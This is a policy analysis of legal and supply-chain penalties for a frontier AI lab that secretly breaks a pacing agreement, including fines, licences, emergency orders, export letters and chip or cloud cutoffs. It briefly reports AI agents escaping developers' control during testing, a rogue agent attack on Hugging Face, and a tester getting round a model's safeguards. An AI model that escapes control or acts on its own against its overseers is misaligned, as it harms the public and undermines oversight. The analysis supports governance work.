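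Under Article 93, the Commission can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. The lab would lose European sales, but it could keep selling the model elsewhere and using it in its own research. Companies sometimes give up those sales without being ordered to. In 2024, Meta kept a new model that handled both images and text out of the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

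California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It lets the state's attorney general seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer for violations such as hiding a serious incident or failing to follow its published safety framework. The requirement to follow the framework is the closest American law comes to penalising defection. If a lab wrote a speed limit into its framework and secretly exceeded it, the state could sue. But the lab could remove the limit without penalty, as long as it published the revised framework and its reasons within 30 days.

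New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The consultancy ML Strategies says that the California and New York laws require only disclosure, and that Illinois was the first state to require independent safety audits of frontier models. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports an emerging consensus behind such laws, which mainly require developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks.

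### What a first broken promise costs

The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, and a broken public promise can count as deception if it was likely to affect customers' choices. The commission might well have a case against a lab that advertised a pause while training in secret. It would have a much weaker case against Anthropic for revising its pause pledge in February, because the company announced the change.

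For a first offence, the FTC can usually only order the company to stop. If the company breaks the order, a court can impose a penalty of about $53,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing breach counts as a separate violation. The Supreme Court further reduced the financial risk of a first offence in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), when it took away the agency's quickest way to win refunds for consumers.

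In 2012 Facebook settled charges that it had broken its privacy promises, and paid nothing. In 2019 it paid $5 billion, about 9 percent of its previous year's revenue, for violating that settlement. Its share price rose when the press reported the figure. A lab might likewise face almost no penalty for its first breach, and in a race that breach may be enough to put it ahead.

States can seek penalties for a first violation. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, and its complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be $400,000. Courts can count many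 more violations than that. In an earlier case over surgical implants, California's courts made Johnson & Johnson pay $302 million at $1,250 per violation, because so many patients and doctors had received misleading material.

Besides penalties, California wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* reports that the changes would include monitoring systems and secure testing environments. Unlike the $2,500 penalty, a claim on profits could grow with the amount a lab stands to gain. OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem every major lab has found. No court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

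### Three percent of last year

OpenAI's revenue was running at a little over $20 billion a year at the end of 2025. Its turnover for the whole of 2025 was lower, but if it had been $20 billion, the largest possible fine under the European cap in 2026 would be $600 million.

OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year by late September 2026, according to press reports based on unnamed sources. At that rate, a $600 million fine would equal about three days of revenue. It would also equal about 0.07 percent of the company's value, which investors put at $852 billion in March. A California penalty of $1 million would equal less than eight minutes of revenue.

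Growth weakens the cap. If a company's revenue multiplies by g in a year, 3 percent of last year's turnover is only 3/g percent of this year's. That is about 2.9 percent for a firm growing by 5 percent, and less than 0.9 percent for one whose revenue multiplies by 3.5. In EU competition cases the cap depends on turnover in the year before the decision. If the courts read the AI Act the same way, a long investigation of a growing lab would raise the maximum fine, but the lab would have had years to use what it gained.

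Even a fine based on current revenue would be too small to offset the gain from breaking the limits. Suppose that breaking them raises the value of an $852 billion company by 1 percent, or about $8.5 billion. A fine of 3 percent of $70 billion in revenue would be $2.1 billion, a quarter of the gain. If the chance of getting caught is one-half, the fine would have to be about $17 billion, or 2 percent of the company's value, which its shareholders could bear. For a company this valuable, the legal cap may limit fines long before its assets do, at least when the gain is this small.

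### What a licence would cover

A licensing law forbids an activity except under certain conditions. In AI, that activity could be training models, deploying them or running a frontier lab.

A training licence would require a lab to get permission before starting a training run above a certain size. A regulator could refuse or suspend the licence before the lab gained anything from the run, though the lab might still improve its methods in smaller runs. A deployment licence would apply to a finished model, and losing it would end sales but not necessarily internal use. A licence for the whole company would work like a bank's, and withdrawing it would stop the entire business, including the parts that had broken no rule.

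The US is not known to require a general licence to train or release frontier models. Congress had not passed a federal AI law as of October, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) treats whether there should be a licensing regime as an open question. Congress would therefore have to create a licence before the government could credibly threaten to withdraw it.

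The closest proposal to a licensing requirement is the FRONTIER Act, which Trahan was reworking in November. The July text, in *The FRONTIER Act* (Trahan's office, 2026), would bar a large developer from developing or operating a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement. This resembles registration more than licensing, because the statement covers only the company's identity, addresses, owners and contacts. The penalty for operating without one would be $10,000 a day.

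The bill's emergency power has more force. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out how it would work:

1. The largest developers would have to hire independent evaluators licensed by the government. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce.
2. The Secretary could issue a provisional order restricting the model's development, deployment or internal use. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger left no time. The order would expire after 45 days.
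3. A final order would require a written finding and would last 90 days. The Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding.
4. The developer could demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. It could then go to the federal district court in Washington, D.C., and appeal from there.

Ignoring an order would cost up to $10 million per violation per day, and a wilful violation would be a crime. A rival bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security fine a company up to $20 million a day for disobeying an emergency order, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). A company with revenue of $70 billion a year takes in about $190 million a day, so it might pay either fine for months if the work were valuable enough, but the threat of prosecution would be harder to treat as a business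 expense.

The FRONTIER Act would do little to protect a pacing agreement, however. The Secretary could use its emergency power only if there were a foreseeable risk that a model would help cause at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A lab that secretly trained past an agreed limit might not pose such a risk. The Secretary would also have to lift the order once the risk had passed, so could not keep it in place as a punishment. If a secret run put a lab six months ahead, and a provisional and a final order then stopped its work for 135 days, the lab would still be about six weeks ahead. To protect an agreement, the law would have to make keeping to the agreed pace a condition of the licence, and let the regulator suspend work until the lead was gone.

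### Anthropic's draft and its critics

In October 2026, Politico reported that Anthropic had shown lawmakers a draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a narrower power than the FRONTIER Act's. To suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C., and show a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a model, and the bill would override some state laws.

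*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, a post on Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, collects other people's reactions to the draft. Nathan Calvin objected that the Commerce Department would have to show in detail why nothing else could prevent the catastrophe, and that the court would give the department's view no deference. The judge would have to consider the harm to the developer, but the draft listed nothing to weigh against it. Calvin thought passing the bill would leave people less protected than they are now, partly because it seemed to stop states from enforcing court orders against dangerous models.

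*How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight US states sued OpenAI on 14 October, each in its own courts. The suits mainly concern harm to children and other vulnerable users of ChatGPT, but according to thezvi the states also want judges to forbid further testing of advanced models until OpenAI has adequate safeguards. Such an order would slow a lab far more than a $1 million fine.

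Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was kinder, calling the bill "pretty reasonable" and seeing some sense in limiting emergency powers that a hostile president could abuse. But he found the bill weaker than the FRONTIER Act in important ways, and was surprised that the government would not license the auditors. He expected unlicensed auditors to compete for the labs' business by offering the cheapest and least troublesome audits.

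Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the bar must not be so high that the power never gets used. He promised changes to the parts on state law, and pointed out that a court could halt a lab's internal use of a model as well as its release. He also said the company would explore ways for the government to adjust the pace of the whole industry, which the draft did not include.

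Mowshowitz wants the government to take a model down first and argue later. Requiring a judge's approval still allows this, because judges can issue emergency orders within hours, sometimes without hearing the other side. The standard of proof is the bigger obstacle. Mowshowitz points out that even the attack on Hugging Face would not have met the draft's thresholds.

### Who switched off Claude Fable 5?

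In June 2026, the government stopped a lab from offering a model without using any of these laws. Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5, a version of its Mythos model with added safeguards for public use. At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including its own foreign employees. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The order did not cover American users, but, as Rozenshtein explains, Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours.

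The two sides disagree about whether the order was justified. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first asked Anthropic, without success, to pause the release after another company reported getting round the safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the flaw could help someone build a working cyber weapon. Anthropic said the tester had found only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also reveal. Commerce lifted the restrictions on 30 June, according to a Congressional Research Service study reported by MeriTalk.

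Commerce probably relied on its power to impose export licence requirements by letter, which takes effect immediately and needs no public consultation. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export law unprecedented. It is doubtful that letting a foreigner use a model on an American server counts as an export. According to S&P Global, Commerce official Jeffrey Kessler conceded that such letters do not necessarily go through the usual review by other agencies.

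| Power | Who decides | How quickly | Role of the courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | European Commission | No fixed deadline | Review afterwards |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Secretary of Commerce | At once in an emergency | Review afterwards |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | When the judge rules | Approval beforehand |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | 90 minutes for Fable 5 | Possible challenge afterwards |

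The letter shows that the US government will act against a leading American lab within hours. It would have a major weakness as a penalty for defection, because it restricted who could use the models but did not order Anthropic to stop training new ones.

### The Pentagon's blacklist

The Defense Department had already acted against Anthropic for refusing to loosen its rules, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally found the company to be a supply-chain risk. The department then ordered Claude removed from its systems within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their work for the department, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*.

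Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August, a federal judge in California set aside the designation made under one statute, finding that the government had misread the law and illegally retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the designation made under the other statute by two votes to one. It ruled that the statute depended on what Anthropic did to its model, regardless of the company's motives. The ban covers work for the Defense Department but not for the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

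The dispute was still open in late November. Anthropic had asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expected the court to agree because it had reversed several earlier rulings that favoured the executive (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

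The government was willing to hurt a leading lab and to defend the decision in court for months. But it did so because the lab would not remove a safeguard, which makes its threats less useful to a safety agreement. If officials punish companies they dislike whether or not those companies comply, even a severe penalty gives a lab less reason to keep its word. Anthropic's wish to put a judge between itself and the Commerce Department looks more reasonable after the events of 2026, even if its draft set the bar too high.

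### The fear of another Arthur Andersen

Authorities in other industries have rarely imposed a penalty that could close a major firm. They remember the case of Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms. In March 2002, federal prosecutors charged it with obstructing justice by destroying documents about its client Enron. Clients began leaving long before the verdict. A jury convicted the firm in June. Securities and Exchange Commission rules barred convicted felons from auditing public companies, so the firm stopped doing that work by the end of August.

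The court sentenced the firm to a $500,000 fine and probation, but losing its clients and its permission to practise did more damage. Most of its 28,000 American employees had no part in the shredding. In 2005 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction because the judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then almost nothing was left of the firm.

Prosecutors grew more careful with large firms. In 2005 they let KPMG, another of the big accounting firms, pay $456 million and avoid trial, although it admitted helping rich clients evade billions in tax. In 2012 they made a similar deal with the bank HSBC, which paid $1.9 billion over money laundering. A few months later, Attorney General Eric Holder told senators that some banks had become so large that it was difficult to prosecute them.

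The fear that a conviction would destroy a company may be exaggerated. Gabriel Markoff examined the public companies convicted of federal crimes between 2001 and 2010, and found none that had failed because of the conviction. But regulators had often softened the consequences. When BNP Paribas pleaded guilty in 2014 to breaking American sanctions and agreed to pay almost $9 billion, New York's regulator let it keep its licence to operate in the state and instead suspended some of its dollar business for a year.

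A government that worries about China, and perhaps depends on a leading lab's models, would probably hesitate even longer before revoking that lab's licence. The BNP Paribas penalty is a better model, because officials can use it without destroying the company. For example, a regulator could ban a defector from large training runs for six months but let it keep serving customers. That would take away some of the lead it had gained by cheating, and employees who had done nothing wrong would keep their jobs.

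### Making executives liable

A government can also punish the people who ordered the breach rather than the company. An executive willing to risk $600 million of shareholders' money may not be willing to risk prison. The FRONTIER Act's criminal penalties for wilfully defying an emergency order are a step towards this, and would matter most to a lab that could easily afford the fine.

It is hard to prove what an executive knew. After Enron collapsed, Congress made chief executives certify their companies' accounts, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully signing false ones. The first chief executive to stand trial under that law, Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, said his subordinates had deceived him. The jury acquitted him in 2005, although several of his finance chiefs had pleaded guilty. A dispute over whether an experiment counted as safety research would give a lab executive an even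 better excuse.

It would help if the chief executive had to sign a narrow statement every quarter, certifying that the lab had started no training run above a stated size and had reported all its computing power. Prosecutors would then only have to prove a specific lie, without settling what the whole agreement meant. Lying to the federal government is already a crime that carries up to five years in prison. The law should also forbid the company to pay its executives' fines, or personal fines would become a business expense.

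### Moving abroad

A lab that moved to escape national penalties would gain little if it kept its old customers, because the EU's rules apply to any developer that sells in the EU, wherever it is based. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance moved from country to country and for years claimed to have no headquarters. It still served Americans, and in 2023 it agreed to pay $4.3 billion to settle US charges. Its founder, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty and served four months in prison, though President Trump pardoned him in 2025.

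Individuals can be harder than companies to punish from abroad. American prosecutors charged Martin Winterkorn, Volkswagen's former chief executive, over the carmaker's cheating on emissions tests, but he stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. American authorities arrested one of his managers, Oliver Schmidt, when he was on holiday in Florida, and a court sentenced him to seven years in prison.

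Frontier labs also need far more equipment than a cryptocurrency exchange does. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, says in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) that no other country is close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips. A lab that left the country could lose access to much of its computing power and to staff who did not want to move. A threat to move to another state is more believable, because the lab could keep its data centres. California's attorney general took that threat seriously enough to obtain a commitment from OpenAI to stay in the state when the company restructured in 2025.

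Regulators would find it hardest to penalize a lab that moved abroad, stopped selling to Americans and Europeans, and used its best model only for its own research. Such a lab would have little revenue or property within their reach. But without those customers, it would struggle to pay for its next training run unless another government or a very patient investor funded it.

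## Could a lab's chips, models or money be cut off or seized?

A lab that fines and licences can't reach would still need chips, electricity, money and people. Cutting off the right one could stop a breach in progress, which a fine can't do. But some cutoffs would take a year or more to hurt the lab, and a lab that has already finished training can keep its model despite most of them.

### New chips and chips already running

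If every supplier stopped selling chips to a defector on the day the other labs discovered the breach, the defector would keep the chips it had, so the damage would depend on how fast it had been growing. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that the company's computing capacity had risen from 0.6 gigawatts in 2024 to about 1.9 in 2025, roughly three times as much. The table shows a lab whose capacity is set to 1 on the day of the cut-off and would otherwise have kept tripling every year.

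| Time since cut-off | Capacity if chips kept arriving | Capacity with no new chips | Share of total computing lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1 | 13% |
| 6 months | 1.7 | 1 | 25% |
| 1 year | 3 | 1 | 45% |
| 2 years | 9 | 1 | 73% |

The last column compares all the computing the lab could have done since the cut-off with what it can do on its old chips. The loss is small at first. If a training run needs all of the lab's current chips for three months, the cut-off would delay it by only about 11 days. A run that needs them for a full year would finish about four months late, because growing capacity would have finished it in about eight months. Taking away the installed chips would stop both runs immediately.

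Better methods further reduce the effect of a chip cutoff. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a lab with no new chips could get nearly three times as much out of its old ones after a year. Its progress would probably be slower, because finding better methods takes experiments that also need chips.

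A lab that expects to win within six months therefore has little to fear from a ban on new chips. Installed chips are harder to cut off. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that labs use, wrote in August 2025 that its products contain no kill switches. Some researchers want chips that stop working unless several parties keep authorising them, but for now the only ways to stop installed chips are to order the owner to shut them down, to enter the building or to cut the power.

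### Rented chips and electricity

A cloud company can lock out a customer within hours, and the customer loses access to the chips it already uses as well as future ones. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a lockout would stop them quickly. It would have little effect on Google, Meta and SpaceXAI, which own large data centres, and Google also designs its own AI chips. An agreement that relied on cloud lockouts would therefore constrain some members far more than others.

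Cutting off a lab's rented computing capacity also requires every provider to take part. If a lab rents equal amounts from four companies and one refuses to cut it off, the lab keeps a quarter of that capacity, perhaps enough to finish a smaller training run.

Cutting off electricity would stop any data centre that cannot generate its own. xAI installed gas turbines beside its Memphis data centre to get power sooner than the local grid could supply it, and a lab with enough turbines could keep running until someone cut off its gas. American utilities generally have to serve customers who pay, so they would need a legal order to disconnect a lab. A 2025 Texas law requires large new data centres to accept disconnection when the grid is close to failing. The equipment to disconnect them will therefore exist, but the law allows its use only during a power shortage and not to penalise a lab.

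### Why nobody can take back a copied model

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up about one terabyte. That fits on a cheap portable drive, and a 10-gigabit connection can send it anywhere in about 13 minutes.

Taking back a model's weights is less reliable than taking back chips, because whoever hands them over may have kept a copy, and no search can prove that they haven't. In 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them on a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to remove them, but copies kept circulating.

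Regulators can order a company to delete a model. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, destroy face recognition models that it had built with customers' pictures. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion under penalty of perjury, so the order depended on the company's honesty. A lab that had already trained a model in secret might also lie about deleting it.

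Even a lab that really deleted its weights would keep much of what it had learned, because its researchers would remember which methods worked. It could also recover some of the model's abilities through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions.

Even after a model's weights have escaped, cutting off computing power would make a hidden copy less valuable. Serving millions of customers, or running thousands of copies to do research, takes far more hardware than storing the weights.

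### Money and staff

A lab that cannot pay its bills eventually loses its cloud service, its electricity and its employees. How soon depends on what it has already paid for. If it bought three months of computing in advance, it could finish a three-month training run even with all its bank accounts frozen.

The other labs could not easily get such a freeze themselves. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the Supreme Court ruled that federal courts generally cannot freeze a company's assets just because someone is suing it for money, so a defector could keep spending until it lost the case. English courts can freeze assets earlier if the defendant looks likely to hide them.

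A lab can also lose researchers, because they can leave and a government can keep some of them away from their work. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Altman returned within five days. Staff who objected to a secret breach could put similar pressure on their managers, though the OpenAI employees were supporting their chief executive against the board.

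The June order against Claude Fable 5 also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and Rozenshtein warns that barring them could remove some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The loss could be large at any American lab. MacroPolo, a research group that studied China, found that 38 percent of top AI researchers at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in China. But many may since have become citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

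### What American law allows

Export controls are the fastest power to use. The Commerce Department issued the Fable 5 order in a private letter, the kind it had often used to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security. The order left Anthropic's other models on sale, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Commerce lifted the order once Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks, DW reported.

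These controls govern what goes abroad or to foreigners, so a lab that trains a model in Texas on its own chips, with American staff, exports nothing. Foreigners' use of a model online may not count as an export either, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, because they see only the model's answers and never its weights. The June letter also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter applied to every foreign national. A company challenged the letter in court on 23 June, a week before Commerce withdrew it.

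Model weights fit export law better, but the rules no longer list them. The Biden administration added them in January 2025. The Trump administration never enforced that rule and formally removed the control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets the president freeze property in which a foreigner has an interest, after declaring an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad. The president could use this power against a Chinese lab with money in New York. It is poorly suited to an American lab, although foreign shareholders would give the government an argument for using it. The Act also protects "informational materials", which may include a model and its answers, according to the Harvard Law Review. The president can take ownership of frozen property only if the country is at war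 or under attack.

A freeze can do lasting damage even if it is unlawful. In 2006 the Treasury froze the accounts of KindHearts, an Ohio charity it suspected of funding Hamas. In 2009 a federal judge ruled that the Treasury had violated the Constitution by acting without a warrant, but by then the charity had been unable to operate for more than three years.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government require suppliers to fill its orders first and allocate scarce goods and services for national defence. The government could redirect a defector's next shipment of chips to someone else if it could show a defence reason. In February 2026 the Pentagon reportedly threatened to use the Act to get Anthropic's model without the company's restrictions. The original Act also let the government requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953.

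Civil forfeiture lets the government keep what it seizes. The government sues the property itself, such as a bank account or servers, and has to show that the property is probably connected to certain crimes. Federal investigators in Texas broke up a ring that had allegedly removed Nvidia's labels from $160 million worth of chip shipments, according to GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have*. Prosecutors said in December 2025 that they had seized more than $50 million in hardware and cash. But breaking a pacing agreement is not a crime, so forfeiture would work only if Congress made it one or if the lab also committed another offence. Chips that the lab rents belong to the cloud company, which could ask for them back as an innocent owner.

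If the lab has committed no crime, the government has to pay for what it seizes. The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court confirmed in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) that this covers movable goods as well as land. If the government took $10 billion worth of chips and paid $10 billion for them, the lab would be no poorer, but it would lose months looking for replacements. Seizure would therefore deny the lab chips for a while but hardly punish it. An order not to train on the chips would probably cost the government less, because courts are less likely to require compensation for a limit on dangerous uses than for taking property away.

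A president who seized a lab's data centres without authority from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. A district judge ruled against him three weeks later, and the Supreme Court upheld that ruling on 2 June by six votes to three. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents this power in 1947. The Defense Production Act still allowed some seizures in 1952, but the government had called its procedure too cumbersome for the emergency.

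Justice Robert Jackson wrote, in the opinion that later courts have relied on most, that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. The government would therefore be in the strongest position if Congress passed a law that made secret training above an agreed limit a crime and let officials shut down the hardware involved. Such a law would also make forfeiture possible.

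### How China can stop a company

China hosts most of the leading labs outside the United States. Its constitution also requires the state to compensate owners when it takes private property, and its civil code lets the authorities requisition goods in an emergency if they pay for their use. But the government can usually stop a company without seizing it.

In 2021 the ride-hailing firm Didi sold shares in New York although Chinese regulators had reportedly urged it to wait. Two days later the internet regulator opened a security review and barred Didi from signing up new users, and two days after that it ordered app stores to remove the app. The regulator fined Didi 8 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion) in 2022 and let it register new users again only in January 2023. No court had to approve any of this. The measures damaged Didi but did not close it, because existing customers could still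 order rides.

Officials can also restrict staff. Some employees of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese lab, reportedly had to hand in their passports in 2025. Beijing could probably stop a Chinese lab faster than Washington could stop an American one, if it wanted to.

### ZTE stopped within a month

ZTE, a Chinese maker of phones and network equipment, depended on American parts. It had supplied Iran and North Korea in breach of American sanctions, and in March 2017 it agreed to a settlement that included $892 million in penalties and a seven-year ban on buying American goods. The Commerce Department suspended the ban as long as ZTE kept its promises. ZTE then told the government that it had disciplined, or would soon discipline, the employees responsible. According to the Commerce Department (2018), ZTE had paid them bonuses instead, and the department activated the ban on 15 April 2018.

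On 9 May, 24 days later, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its main operations had ceased. DW's *Chinese telecoms giant ZTE fears collapse* reported that the company still had enough cash, but the loss of parts had shut it down. A record fine had earlier failed to make ZTE keep its word.

A ban on new chips would not stop a lab as quickly as a ban on components stopped ZTE. ZTE used up components with every phone it built, while a lab can keep training models on the same chips. Rented computing power and electricity are the closest equivalents for a lab, because it consumes them continuously.

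The ban on ZTE lasted 89 days. On 13 May, President Trump posted that he and President Xi were working to get ZTE back into business, giving as his reason "Too many jobs in China lost" (Senator Reed's office, *Senate Banking Committee Votes 23-2 to Rebuke Trump on ZTE Reprieve*). His trade adviser Peter Navarro called the deal to lift the ban a "personal favor" to Xi, meant to create goodwill before a summit with North Korea (Fortune, 2018). China had also made lifting the ban a key demand in trade talks (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. lifts ban on ZTE after the Chinese firm pays $1.4-billion penalty*, 2018).

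Under the new settlement, ZTE paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow at an American bank. It also replaced its whole board and senior leadership and accepted compliance monitors chosen by the Commerce Department for ten years. The department suspended a new ban for the same period. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said, "We still retain the power to shut them down again" (Fortune, *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine*, 2018).

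In June the Senate voted 85 to 10 for a defence bill that would have restored the ban, according to The Week's *Senate rebukes Trump, votes to reinstate penalties against ZTE*. Negotiators from both houses dropped the provision a month later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress to leave Trump's deal with China's ZTE untouched* (2018).

ZTE's rivals could conclude from this that the United States would cut off a large company for breaking a settlement, even at some cost to the company's American suppliers. But the president restored ZTE's access to those suppliers when he wanted something from the Chinese government. A leading AI lab would have at least as much political value to its own government or a foreign one.

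### Huawei had time to prepare

The United States has restricted sales to Huawei, a Chinese technology company, for over seven years. The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List, its main trade blacklist, in May 2019, but soon granted temporary exemptions and kept extending them. Foreign factories could keep making chips that Huawei designed until September 2020, and Huawei used those 16 months to stockpile parts.

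The cut-off hurt Huawei badly once it took full effect. The company sold Honor, its cheaper phone brand, and its revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021. But it still had its large network equipment business, its customers in China and government support. In August 2023, sooner than many American officials had expected, it released a phone with an advanced processor made in a Chinese factory. By 2024 its revenue had recovered to 862 billion yuan, close to its 2020 record of 891 billion.

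Huawei now also sells AI chips, but it did not develop all of its supply at home. In 2024, analysts at TechInsights took apart one of its AI processors and found a chip made by TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer that was supposed to have stopped serving Huawei. Another company had apparently ordered the chips.

These substitutes would weaken a cut-off aimed at a Chinese lab. Chinese companies supplied 41 percent of China's AI server market in 2025, while Nvidia's share had fallen from about 95 percent in 2022 to 55 percent, according to Mills (2026), in *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*. This suggests that a Chinese lab cut off from Nvidia could turn to other suppliers, though market share doesn't show that the Chinese chips are as good, and local products will gain share anyway where the best foreign ones are banned. An American lab has no comparable domestic alternative to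 the few companies that supply all its competitors.

### Would suppliers turn away their biggest customers?

Cloud companies have dropped small customers over their conduct. Amazon stopped hosting Parler, a social network popular with Trump's supporters, within days of the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. A frontier lab is a far more valuable customer. In January 2026, Microsoft disclosed that OpenAI accounted for about 45 percent, or some $280 billion, of its $625 billion in contracted future business. Microsoft also owns a large stake in OpenAI, so cutting OpenAI off would reduce both Microsoft's sales and the value of its investment.

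A supplier that cut off a lab without a legal order might also have to pay damages for breach of contract. The agreement could require members to accept a clause in every cloud contract that suspends service if an arbitrator finds they have broken the agreement. That would protect the supplier from the customer's claim, but competitors who arrange to cut off a rival's supplies risk an antitrust case for boycotting it. Google's position would be especially awkward because it rents computing power to Anthropic while also owning part of the company and competing with it.

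Suppliers may also need to face penalties, as Seagate's sales to Huawei show. When the restrictions on Huawei tightened in 2020, Seagate's two main competitors in hard drives stopped selling to the company. Seagate kept selling and became Huawei's only supplier of hard drives, shipping $1.1 billion worth. Each supplier that obeys a ban makes breaking it more profitable for the last one still selling. In 2023 Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million penalty, which Commerce said was more than twice the profit from its sales to Huawei. By Becker's rule, a penalty of exactly twice the profit deters a supplier only if it expects at least an even chance of being caught.

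Nvidia requires buyers of its most powerful servers to certify how they use them and to allow inspections. But GZERO Media reports that Nvidia and the server maker Super Micro often leave those checks to local salespeople, who have an interest in selling. The Justice Department has accused Super Micro employees of illegally sending $510 million worth of servers to China, using dummy servers to fool inspectors and a hairdryer to loosen the labels.

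Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company suspected of diverting chips to China, in June 2025. The US Commerce Department had already asked for its sales records by then, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*. The government blacklisted Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to it.

Suppliers may be more useful as informants. The report that led to the June order came from Amazon's researchers, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Amazon is one of Anthropic's main investors and supplies it with computing power, yet its findings helped take Anthropic's best product off the market. Amazon is not known to have withheld any computing power. A cloud company can also see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, which would help reveal a secret training run. The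 supplier would lose much less by reporting this to an evaluator than by giving up the customer.

### Smuggled chips and rented ones

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, according to A Plebe's Site's *Chip Smuggling* (2026). That might be as much as a third of China's computing power. The scale is very uncertain, since the top of the range is more than five times the bottom. Even the low figure is nearly three times the 100,000 H100s in the data centre that xAI opened in Memphis in 2024.

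Smuggling chips into China works partly because the United States can't enforce its laws there. Chinese dealers can sell the chips openly, and GZERO Media points out that universities and research institutes have bought them on the public record. A defector in California could not buy smuggled chips openly, and it would have to install tens of thousands of them in a building that the power company, the contractors and hundreds of employees knew about.

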